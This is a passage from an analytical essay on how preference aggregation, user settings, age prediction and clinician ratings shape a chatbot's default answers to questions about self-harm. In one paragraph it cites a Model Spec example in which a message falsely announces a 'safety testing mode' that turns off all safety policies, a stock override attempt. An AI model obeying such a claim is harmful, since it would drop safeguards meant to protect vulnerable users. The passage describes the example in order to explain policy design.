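The problem of the reworded refusal also arises here. Developers usually get the replies for comparison by sampling from a language model, which may produce many versions of the same answer. The number of versions can then affect the result, even though it reflects how the model generates text and not anyone's preferences. One proposed fix gives less weight to replies with many near-copies. But someone must still decide what counts as a copy, for instance whether a refusal that names a crisis line is the same answer as one that does not.

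The Borda result describes which reply scores highest, but a chatbot may instead vary its replies, choosing better-scoring ones more often. For that case, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assumed that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of a reply's features. They found that ordinary training then has the same effect on people's welfare as drawing a rater at random for each question and giving the reply that rater would choose. Choosing between R and F, such a chatbot would refuse 46% of the time.

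Under Borda count, raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. The random-rater version removes this incentive if raters always choose the reply they prefer, because a lie matters only when the rater who told it is drawn, and it then produces a reply that rater likes less.

### How much average welfare training can lose

Pairwise comparisons are a poor guide to making people as well off as possible on average, because they record which reply a person prefers but not by how much. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average utility can be lost as a result. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could have achieved to the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people could have been twice as well off on average.

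They assume that each reply gives each person a utility between 0 and 1, and that people usually choose the reply they like better but sometimes do not. A number β measures how reliably they choose. When β is 5, someone picks a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

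(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5.

A simplified version of their construction shows why. Suppose 20 of 100 people value reply A at 1 and every other reply at 0, while the other 80 value A at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. When β is 5, the 20 almost always choose A, and the 80 choose it about 38% of the time because they only slightly prefer the alternatives. A therefore wins half of its comparisons and looks no better than any other reply. But its average utility is 0.20, while every other reply averages 0.08.

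Ordinary training does worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues prove that if the developer lets the model change freely, the distortion of Borda count, and so of RLHF, is at most the square of the expression above. When β is 5, the distortion is therefore above 2.5 and at most about 6.4. In practice, developers keep a model close to its earlier version, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. With some ways of choosing which replies to compare, the distortion has no upper limit.

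Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, matches the minimum in all these settings. It uses no reward model and searches for a mixture of replies that no permitted alternative beats on average, much like the maximal lottery.

These bounds describe the worst possible populations, and results for real ones may be much better. The bounds also assume that the goal is to maximize average utility. If the invented scores measured utility, that goal would favor refusal, which leaves people who self-injure with a score of 0. Someone who thinks that is wrong would have little reason to want a method that tracks the average closely.

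Asking each person more questions can help. As Halpern and colleagues explain, one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong opposing views, but two can under some assumptions. The developer has to track which answers came from the same person, though. RLHF pools everyone's answers, so Gölz and colleagues' lower bound applies to it however many comparisons each person makes.

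### Training for the worst-off group

Some researchers have tried to build maximin into training. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) first sorts raters into clusters by assigning each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts that person's choices, refitting the models, and repeating until the clusters stop changing. It then trains the chatbot in steps, each time finding the cluster with the lowest expected reward and improving the replies for that cluster.

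In one test, the language model GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups with different tastes. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, an ordinary reward model predicted the smaller group's choices only 42% of the time, worse than chance. By the smaller group's standards, replies from chatbots trained on such lopsided data beat the original model's in about 45% of comparisons. Maximin training raised this to 56–60%, and results for the larger group also improved slightly.

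This is encouraging, but the comparison partly reflects the lopsided data. Maximin's advantage for the same group shrinks to 2 to 8 percentage points against ordinary training with equal groups, and the test used only 50 prompts. Another of the experiments involved preferences that are easier to reconcile than those in the dispute over self-harm. One group wanted positive movie reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can be both, whereas a chatbot cannot both refuse a question and answer it frankly.

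Maximin can also give a different result when the chatbot can vary its replies. In the invented case, always talking supportively leaves people who self-injure with a score of 3. A chatbot that refused 44% of the time, answered frankly 41% of the time and talked supportively 15% of the time would give every group an average of about 4.6, which is better by the maximin standard. But chance would decide whether the woman with the wound got advice or a refusal, and the relatives would know that many people like her were getting the answer they feared.

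A more basic objection is that maximin gives any dissatisfied group, however small, something close to a veto. If a fourth group with one member scored S at 0, all three options would tie at 0 and the rule could no longer choose between single replies. The result depends heavily on how the researchers divide people into groups.

Someone who accepts the goal may still do better with a different method. *APPA* (2026) reports tests in which the worst-off group consistently scored lower under training on the lowest group score than under a rule that adapted during training. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) addresses the earlier step of deciding whose feedback to collect. Its method gives each group a weight and uses one parameter to set how strongly to favor whoever is worst off. When that parameter is extreme enough, the maximin choice is best regardless of the weights, so a designer who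 wants to give one group priority cannot also favor the worst-off group as strongly as possible.

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a compromise that maximizes average welfare, but only among models that keep every person or group above a minimum, or floor. They show that this amounts to giving extra weight to whoever would otherwise fall below the floor. They tested the method on 2,387 people's preferences about chatbot replies. Ordinary training, and even maximizing average welfare, left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. With a floor, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare declined as the floor rose.

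Suppose the company in the invented case must give everyone the same reply. With a floor of 0, it would still refuse, because R has the highest mean. With a floor of 1, it would have to choose S, the only option that gives every group at least 1 point. The outcome therefore depends on the floor, and Wojtowicz and colleagues say they do not address the governance question of who should set it.

The guarantee can be stronger if the chatbot can treat people differently. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Gölz and colleagues' best guarantee to every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap, by giving different groups different replies. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

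Coffee is a favorable case because each person drinks their own cup. The method measures how well people like the replies they receive, but worried relatives care about the replies someone else receives, so giving the relatives a more cautious chatbot would not address their worry. The system also needs information about which groups a user belongs to, and a single message from the woman with the wound does not provide it.

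### Letting a designer name the jury

The methods described so far use mathematics to balance the judgments of whichever raters a company has. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead asks the designer to choose whose judgments should count. Its system learns to predict how each individual rater would judge a new item. The designer then specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, such as how many seats go to women or to Black raters. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted judgments within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

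Gordon and colleagues tested this on toxic comments, where raters often disagree. Predicting each rater's answer gave an average error of 0.61 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.90 when giving one answer for everyone. They also asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 juries they could analyze had 2.9 times the share of non-White members in the original data, and reversed 13.6% of a standard system's decisions on average. Most of the reversed decisions were on comments that had divided raters more than usual.

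In the invented case, a jury with four seats for each group gives S and F a mean score of 5 each. Moving one seat from the relatives to the people who self-injure makes F the winner, and moving one the other way makes S the winner. With six relatives and three members from each of the other groups, R wins. Gordon and colleagues' system can search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision, which would show the company how much depended on a single seat.

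An explicit jury is easier to criticize than a rater pool that nobody chose deliberately, but it isn't necessarily fairer. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could leave out a relevant group or include people with harmful views, and that a company might use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition, which would at least let bereaved parents see that they had been left out.

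The jurors are also only predictions, so unlike real jurors, they cannot hear one another's reasons or change their minds after learning something new. The system can include only people who resemble its raters, so it cannot represent teenagers if none supplied ratings.

### Comparing one person's scores with another's

The mean score and maximin both treat a 9 from a relative as equal to a 9 from someone who self-injures. The ratings don't show that the two mean the same thing. One person may use the whole scale while another, who feels just as strongly, avoids its ends.

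Small differences of this kind can decide the result. If the relatives felt the same but gave every option a score 10% lower, the means would be 4.33 for R, 4.28 for S and 4.40 for F, and the frank answer would win. If the company instead stretched each group's original scores so that its least favorite option got 0 and its favorite got 10, the means would be 4.60 for R, 5.06 for S and 4.20 for F, and supportive talk would win. Each of the three options can therefore win without any change in what people want. Researchers who average psychiatrists' scores face the same problem, because people with the same training can still use a scale differently.

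Scoring also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the people who self-injure saw that refusal was about to win, they could each raise their score for S from 3 to 4. The mean for S would rise to 4.80, enough to beat R. The relatives could respond by lowering their own scores for S.

Using only rankings would avoid the problem of comparing scores, but it would lose information about how strongly people feel. That loss is why the chatbot in the Pell Grant example failed low-income students. Stretching everyone's scores to the same range has a different problem, because it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. It would give a relative who fears a death the same influence as a clinician who finds one reply slightly unprofessional.

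Still, anyone who claims that one default is worse overall is already comparing harms to different people. The company could make that comparison less arbitrary by giving raters shared reference points, for example by asking whether a refusal is worse than a night in an emergency room. It could also check whether reasonable adjustments to the scores change which default wins. In the invented case they do, so the company shouldn't base its decision on the 0.28-point lead for refusal.

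### Preferences are not harms

A second objection is that the ratings measure what people want a chatbot to do, not how much harm its responses cause. The relatives' 9 for refusal doesn't show that refusal protects anyone, and the 10 that people who self-injure give the frank answer doesn't show that it is safe for them. Because people can want responses that harm them and fear harmless ones, a company that trains on preferences might end up with a popular default that injures more people.

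Part of the remedy is to ask different people about facts and about values. A vote is a poor way to estimate how many infections a frank answer prevents. Averaging forecasts can work, but the most weight should go to people who predict well rather than those with the most at stake. The people affected have a better claim to be heard on how bad each outcome is. The company could combine their answers with research on outcomes, as in the earlier threshold for frankness.

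Because there is so little research to draw on, many of the scores would combine a guess about consequences with a judgment about how much those consequences matter. An aggregation rule cannot separate the two afterward.

Preferences also matter apart from harm. An adult's wish for information about her own wound counts in favor of answering her, even if someone else expects the answer to do her little good. The relatives' wishes are partly about how another adult should live. Some people would give such wishes no weight but still count the grief the relatives would suffer. A rule that takes only scores as input cannot separate the wishes from the grief.

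### Small groups and unwanted compromises

Small groups often lose under rules that count everyone equally. A single loss may be fair, but a group that is outnumbered on one question about self-harm will probably be outnumbered on the next. Extra weight or a floor can protect it, but then a few people can make the default much worse for everyone else. When Wojtowicz and colleagues introduced floors, most of the resulting loss came from a small number of people whose preferences were hard to satisfy.

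Rules that avoid this can have the opposite fault. Supportive talk wins under pairwise majority, Borda count and maximin, yet 80 of the 100 people score it below 5. The relatives may think it keeps the woman talking to a machine, and she gets no help with her wound. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count favors replies acceptable to many over replies that some people love and others hate, and that critics think it rewards blandness.

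Defenders of compromise can point out that the alternatives leave one group with nothing. A default that everyone can tolerate may also last longer, because no group has a strong reason to campaign against it.

A better reply may be to change the options. The invented vote offered only general caution or general frankness, but a company can set different defaults for different questions. Suppose the relatives give 9 points to caution about lethality and 1 to caution about wound care, while the people who self-injure give 9 points to frankness about wound care and 1 to frankness about lethality. A chatbot that was cautious about lethality and frank about wound care would give each group 9 of its 10 points.

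Trades like this work only when the groups care most about different questions. Both groups may give 9 points to the question of advice on safer self-injury. The company then has nothing to trade, and any single default will leave one group with a serious complaint.

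## Letting users choose: settings, age groups and inferred context

If any single default leaves one group with a serious complaint, a company could use more than one. In the invented vote over refusal, supportive talk and frankness, the highest-scoring single reply averaged 4.74 out of 10. If each of the 100 people got their favorite reply, the average would be 9.14, and no group would have to outvote another.

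The second figure is misleading, though, because the relatives were scoring what a chatbot should say to someone else. Letting users choose works better when people disagree about how they want to be treated themselves. A setting could satisfy both the users in Tang and colleagues' study who preferred blunt refusals and those who preferred gentle ones.

### Settings and instructions from the user

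The simplest mode is a setting that the user turns on once and that applies to later conversations. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes one such setting. When an adult turns it on, ChatGPT may respond more cautiously to subjects such as graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges and unhealthy dieting. OpenAI's list does not name self-harm, though it ends with a catch-all for other sensitive content. The setting only adds caution, so an adult who finds the default too guarded cannot use it to get franker responses.

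A user can also give an instruction in the chat. The woman with the wound could write that she already knows the crisis line's number and wants only advice on keeping the wound clean. Whether the chatbot should comply depends on how the company ranks instructions. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), root-level rules are fixed limits. In one example, a message announces a "safety testing mode" in which all safety policies are off, and the model is still supposed to refuse a forbidden request.

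OpenAI replaced that version on October 29, 2026. The new one is organized around five core values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the ranking has hardly changed. Users can still override a user-level principle by saying so explicitly, and even an implied wish can override the weakest defaults.

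Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, users can make a request much like the woman's. They can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk. A self-inflicted wound is arguably a sign of risk, so Claude might not follow the instruction in the case where she wants it to. Claude is also supposed to examine requests to loosen a default more closely than requests to tighten one.

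Chatbots vary widely in how readily they follow such instructions. In Nepal and colleagues' test, the scripted users were in effect giving one each time they declined a referral. Some chatbots complied at once, while others almost never did.

Research on social media suggests that people also have trouble knowing what a setting will do. Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, showed 24 users mock-ups of word filters, toxicity sliders and on-off switches. Participants wanted to know what each level would remove, and choosing took effort. A slider from "cautious" to "frank" for answers about self-harm would have the same problem, because one user might expect it to allow answers about wound care and another might expect answers about lethality. Separate switches for each kind of question would be clearer, but the company would have to show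 people a menu of questions about self-harm.

### Configuration by a business

Suppose a harm-reduction charity builds a chatbot for adults who self-injure. In the chatbot's instructions, the charity describes its service and clients, and asks for detailed advice on wound care, fewer referrals to crisis lines and an easy way to reach its own staff. These instructions change the chatbot's default behavior for everyone who uses the service. The charity cannot remove a restriction on information about self-injury methods if the AI developer has made it a root-level rule.

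The charity could provide some safeguards that a general-purpose chatbot lacks, such as checking that each client is an adult, explaining the risks before asking for consent, and arranging for someone to follow up. If it worked with a clinic, it might also meet NICE's conditions for harm reduction, which include ongoing care and an agreed plan. A charity that opened the same chatbot to anyone on the internet would provide none of these safeguards, and the model would have only the charity's word that the users were adults.

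Businesses can also make a chatbot more cautious. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-made teen safety policies that a business can use with a classifier. Schools and employers can lock ChatGPT's sensitive-content setting for everyone in a workspace. But a business that configures nothing may get a franker chatbot than the public one. Cantor and colleagues found this for Claude when they compared apps against direct access.

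### Assignment by age

Companies already set defaults by age on a large scale. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the mode that ChatGPT has used since August for users who say they are 13 to 17 or who its system estimates are under 18.

The mode builds on four commitments that OpenAI published in December 2025: to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage support from people offline, to treat teenagers neither condescendingly nor as adults, and to make clear what they can expect. In conversations about self-harm, ChatGPT should apply stronger guardrails, offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to turn to someone they trust. If the danger is imminent, it should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis resource. ChatGPT would therefore probably strongly urge a 14-year-old who asked the woman's question to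 tell an adult, whatever else it advised.

Because some users give a false age, ChatGPT also predicts users' ages. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The prediction can override the date of birth the user gave. It can also change later, so an adult who has been using the adult mode can be moved into the teen mode. That adult can leave the teen mode by giving a live selfie or government ID to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate.

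OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the January announcement of the rollout, includes depictions of self-harm among the content that ChatGPT reduces for predicted minors. Teenagers cannot turn off the sensitive-content setting, but a parent with a linked account may be able to, and other teen protections then remain. Parents cannot read the conversations, though they may get an alert in some high-risk situations. The choice thus passes from the teenager to a parent, and the teenager may be hiding self-harm from that parent.

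Other companies have excluded minors instead of giving them a different default. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chat for people under 18 in November 2025. The following month, Anthropic said that users of its Claude app had to be at least 18 and that it disabled accounts it confirmed belonged to minors. Exclusion avoids the question of how an AI should answer minors only if the company can identify them.

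### What tests of the teen mode found

In October 2026 Common Sense Media's research arm published the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The institute sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. The institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it tests.

Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that age prediction did not move any of the institute's adult-registered test accounts into the teen mode. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts mentioning things like puberty and middle-school homework. They eventually wrote that they were 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies but still treated the accounts as adults'. A week may be too short for a system that relies on patterns over time,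 but a child in crisis could need the teen mode's protections sooner.

The mode also changed the replies teenagers received, though only partly for the better. For prompts that clinical reviewers thought called for a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23% after the launch. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%, while ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. Someone who fears active rescue might consider these changes an improvement, but many bereaved parents would not. The underlying model also changed between the two rounds of testing, which could explain some of the difference.

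The alerts to parents were unreliable. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, testers talked explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, in some cases for an hour, and no alert arrived. The four alerts they received came from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, but Fowler reports failures well after that. A parent who is less watchful because the alerts are on may be worse off than one without them.

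### What prediction errors do to the two modes

An age predictor can mistake minors for adults or adults for minors. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, including 100,000 minors, and its predictor mistakes 10% of the minors for adults and 5% of the adults for minors.

| | Placed in adult mode | Placed in teen mode |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Adults | 855,000 | 45,000 |

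Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so a third of the people in the teen mode are adults even though the predictor classifies 95% of adults correctly. The share of minors in the adult mode falls from 10% to about 1.2%.

This could change which default is better. If frank answers harmed only minors, they would fail the earlier example's 2% threshold for the whole population but pass it in the adult mode. But the adult mode also includes vulnerable adults, whom frank answers could harm.

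The company also has to decide how strong the evidence must be before the predictor classifies someone as an adult. Suppose a stricter cutoff halves the share of minors classified as adults, to 5%, but classifies 15% of adults as minors. It would keep 5,000 more minors out of the adult mode but put 90,000 more adults in the teen mode. It is better only if misplacing a minor is more than 18 times as bad as misplacing an adult, so people who disagree about the default will probably disagree about the cutoff too.

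Verification reduces the burden on adults placed in the wrong age group if they are willing to use it. But TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many of these adults minded having to hand over personal details to correct a chatbot's mistake more than they minded the extra step.

OpenAI's announcement and help page give no error rates. The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says the system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million minors. The figure emerged in a dispute over a planned "Adult Mode" with erotic content. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the mode, and the company has postponed it indefinitely. A mode that allowed adults to discuss self-harm frankly would have the same problem, since any minor mistaken for an adult would be exposed to whatever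 it allows.

### Inferring risk from the conversation

A chatbot can also adjust its default based on what the user has written so far. The user doesn't have to choose a setting, and the chatbot can respond differently to two adults, or to the same adult on two nights.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an update introduced in May that trained ChatGPT to connect a request with earlier signs of distress, so a question that looks ordinary on its own may get a more cautious answer. To carry over signs from earlier conversations, a separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. When the combined context suggests danger, ChatGPT may try to calm the situation, withhold details or suggest something safer.

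In tests built from difficult cases, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests spanning several conversations, the improvements with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, were 39% and 52% respectively. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so these figures don't show how often responses were still unsafe. A 50% improvement could take the rate of safe responses from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

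The published figures also don't include how often ChatGPT becomes cautious without good reason, although OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies with and without summaries in everyday chats. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones because serious risk is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 involves serious risk, and a system detects 90% of those but also flags 1% of the rest, only about 8% of the conversations it flags involve serious risk. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* warns that predictions of suicide and self-harm are already poor and that privacy risks limit them further.

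A false alarm does less harm if the chatbot asks a question than if it withholds an answer. Errors in the notes may also persist from one conversation to the next. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy.

OpenAI describes the system as using context mainly to decide when to add caution, but context could also justify a franker answer. If the woman had written last week that she self-injures to cope, has no wish to die and sees a therapist, a chatbot would have more reason to answer her question about the wound in full. A note limited to signs of danger might include the self-injury but omit that she sees a therapist and doesn't want to die.

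### Advance instructions for a crisis

A user may choose a frank mode when she is doing well and still have it on during a very bad night. Or she may use a cautious mode until that night and then turn it off. She chose the setting in both cases, but it is not clear that the chatbot should follow it.

One partial remedy is to let people make a mode stricter immediately but require them to wait a day to loosen it. Many suicidal crises are short, so some might pass during the delay. The rule would work badly for questions about wound care, which cannot wait a day, but better for questions more directly related to lethality, if a company let any mode change how those are answered.

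Another remedy is an advance instruction, which a person writes while well for times when they are unwell. The woman might write that if she ever says she wants to die, the chatbot should ask whether she has called her sister, should not discuss methods however she phrases the request, and should not start with a hotline number. People with mental illness already make similar arrangements with their clinicians. Self-binding directives, for example, ask clinicians to follow a patient's earlier instruction even if the patient later objects. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analyzed answers from 565 people who reported having bipolar disorder, and 82% endorsed these directives. Most supporters said they did so because their thinking and decisions become distorted when they are ill.

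There is some evidence that such planning helps. *Interventions to Reduce Compulsory Psychiatric Admissions* (De Jong, Kamperman and colleagues, 2016) pooled trials of advance statements and found that the statements reduced the risk of compulsory admission by 23%. The patients' clinicians knew about the statements, and the trials do not show whether an instruction to a chatbot would prevent self-harm.

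Deciding when the instruction applies is harder for a chatbot than for a psychiatric clinician, who can assess whether the patient still has the capacity to decide. A chatbot would have to infer this from text and could make mistakes, such as treating a change of mind as a loss of capacity. If the instruction only tells the chatbot to withhold information, following it by mistake deprives the user of an answer that she may be able to find elsewhere. If it tells the chatbot to contact someone over her objection, a mistake could bring about the intervention she fears.

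Companies might therefore start with instructions about what a chatbot should discuss and whom it should suggest, and require much more certainty before it contacts anyone. ChatGPT already has one feature that people set up ahead of time. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* notes that adults can add a Trusted Contact "for extra support".

### People who never choose, and people outside the conversation

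Most people leave settings alone, so they still get the default the company chose. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 studies and found that making an option the default considerably increased how often people ended up with it, by 0.68 standard deviations on average, though the effect varied widely. The Washington Post's *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them* (2024) reported that by the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had turned on parental supervision.

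A good setting could still make the dispute over the default easier to settle, if the people who most need something different find it. Suppose again that the harm to a vulnerable person (F) is 100, and that a refusal does 10 units of harm to a fifth of the other askers and 1 unit to the rest, an average of 2.8. Frankness is then the better default if it would harm fewer than about 2.7% of askers. If everyone in that fifth switched to a frank mode, the average harm of refusal among those who stayed would fall to 1 and the threshold to about 1%, which strengthens the case for a cautious default. If only one in ten of them switched, the threshold would fall only to 2.6%.

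If a company made everyone choose settings at sign-up, some might click whatever is quickest. Someone who opens an account to get help with a spreadsheet has little reason to think about how a chatbot should discuss self-harm.

A user's choice can also reveal a diagnosis. A switch labeled "frank answers about self-harm" would identify almost everyone who turned it on as someone who self-injures or lives with someone who does. An advance instruction would reveal more. Teenagers have less control over such information. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a linked parent decides whether the teenager's conversations help train OpenAI's models, and training is on by default. A broader label, such as "plain answers about health risks", would protect privacy but tell the chatbot less. Predicting what each person would find harmful avoids the label but requires many ratings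 from each user.

Bereaved parents object to choice for a different reason. They worry about other people's settings. Jhaver and Zhang (2023) found a similar split over social media in *Do users want platform moderation or individual control?*, which surveyed 984 US adults about hate speech, violent content and sexually explicit content. The more people believed that a type of content harmed others, the less they favored personal settings over platform-wide rules. Strong supporters of free speech tended to favor personal settings.

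Someone who accepts that adults may take risks with their own bodies can reply that grief, however terrible, does not entitle a parent to choose another adult's mode. This reply is much weaker for children and for adults whose choice has been distorted by a crisis. It also depends on the mode's answers reaching only the person who chose it, which a company cannot guarantee when people share accounts and copy answers into forums.

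### One viewpoint or several

A chatbot might avoid choosing a side by presenting several. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from adapting to one user. A steerable model can take on a particular perspective or set of values when someone asks for it. An "Overton" answer, named after the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable, instead covers all the reasonable responses to a question. (Their third kind of pluralism matches the proportions in which a population gives different answers.)

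Modes are a form of steering, so steerable models raise the same problems as letting users choose. They also need limits on which perspectives they will adopt. The regulars of the 1990s Usenet group, for example, had a coherent view of suicide, and a user in crisis could ask a chatbot to answer as one of them.

An answer that covers several views suits a question such as whether harm reduction encourages self-injury. A chatbot can explain why NSUN defends harm reduction, why many clinicians object and how little research there is, and let the reader decide. The company still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include.

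Presenting several views works less well for the woman who asked how to look after her wound. Explaining what clinicians, parents and people who self-injure think of her question would delay the answer and might feel like a reproach. The chatbot would also still have to choose between frankness and caution. If it includes practical details in any of the views, she gets information that some people wanted it to withhold. If it leaves them out of every view, she gets a cautious answer with a longer explanation.

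In a crisis, the chatbot may still be able to offer a short choice between kinds of help. It could tell her which signs mean that the wound needs treatment tonight, then ask whether she would rather talk through how to care for it, find a way to get through the next hour or work out whom she could tell. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study wanted several options like this, and choosing between them takes little effort for someone who is exhausted. The chatbot must still offer only help it is allowed to provide.

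The longer comparison of views could come earlier, when she is well and choosing a mode or writing an advance instruction. She could then read why some people who self-injure regret getting frank answers and why others regret being refused, and have time to think about which group she resembles.

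## Deferring to clinicians: what their agreement can and cannot settle

Choosing a mode asks a lot of someone who is unwell, so a company might prefer to let clinicians decide how its chatbot should respond. Psychiatrists, psychologists and counselors treat people who self-injure, and many have also met families after a death. The argument for deferring to them has three premises:

1. Clinicians know which responses help and which do harm.
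2. They agree with one another closely enough to produce a rule.
3. Their aims match those of the people affected.

If all of this is true, a company can follow what trained health professionals agree on, as shown by guidelines, expert panels or matching ratings. Their agreement is the easiest part to test, because researchers can give several clinicians the same chatbot replies and compare their scores.

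### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues ran such a test in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). Four AI models each answered 90 invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Three certified psychiatrists scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Two were how severe any harm could be and how likely it was. The other six were correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical next steps, and "boundaries", or how clearly the chatbot explained its limits. Before scoring, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practicing.

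The psychiatrists still agreed poorly. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from the raters, including their mistakes. At 1, all raters give a reply the same score, and near 0, a score depends almost entirely on who gave it. Values below 0.40 are commonly considered poor. The psychiatrists' results ranged from 0.09 for boundaries to 0.30 for active listening, and the figure for all eight factors together was 0.27.

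Averaging makes the scores steadier. The average of three psychiatrists' scores had a reliability of 0.53, and by the standard formula the average of nine would reach about 0.77. For boundaries, reaching the same reliability would take more than 30 psychiatrists. But a steady average shows only that another panel of similar psychiatrists would produce the same compromise.

Suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed subjects. Scores for replies about suicidal thoughts differed from the three raters' average by 0.60 points, compared with 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues call suicide and self-harm the most contested categories, although disagreement was slightly greater for hallucinations in their own data. The differences between subjects are small on a five-point scale, but seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm, which made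 up only a fifth of the set.

Reliability was low partly because the replies were fairly good. The most lenient psychiatrist gave an average score of 4.2 and the strictest 3.6. When most replies are decent, even modest differences between raters can outweigh the differences between replies. Adding some plainly dangerous replies would probably have raised the reliability, even if every psychiatrist had scored the original replies the same way. But developers mostly need help choosing between decent replies, and these psychiatrists disagreed about those.

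### Three outlooks and an average that matches nobody

In interviews after the ratings, the psychiatrists described different ideas of what a good reply should do. Expert A put safety first and began by asking "could this hurt someone?" A reply that avoided active harm generally passed, even if it offered little else. Expert B cared most about engagement and considered a safe reply a failure if it was so cold that the person closed the chat and never tried again. Expert C emphasized cultural context, since a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another. C thought a chatbot that has no information about a user's circumstances should state plainly what it is.

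Suppose the woman with the wound gets a reply that expresses concern and gives a crisis line's number but doesn't mention the wound. A might judge it safe. B might worry that she will stop writing, and C might object that calling a stranger for help may not be safe for her.

Averaging such views can produce a score that reflects neither of them, as the scores for boundaries show. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies because C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A scored 4. The average of those two scores is 3, which the scoring guide reserves for a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still a little too directive, and neither psychiatrist judged these replies that way.

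An average score can be useful even if it matches no individual rater's. If C were two points stricter than A about everything, averaging their scores would rank the replies in the same order as A's scores alone, and training depends mostly on that order. Averaging causes more trouble when raters prefer different replies, as A and B would if one reply was safer and the other warmer. Jafari and colleagues found signs that the raters differed in more than strictness. B's scores for empathy and boundaries rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.90), while C's were almost unrelated (0.05). However, C's boundaries scores hardly varied, which alone could explain much of that result.

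The paper also interprets C's high harm scores as a sign that C found the replies more dangerous than A and B did, but in the scoring guide a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If C followed the guide, C thought the replies were safer than A and B did, though cold and unclear about their limits.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. The interviews support this for boundaries, where A and C stated incompatible standards. The evidence is weaker for the other disagreements. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so we don't know how consistent their own scores would have been. People can also construct a coherent philosophy when asked to explain their scores afterward. And three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each outlook is in the profession.

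### Why other clinicians agreed more

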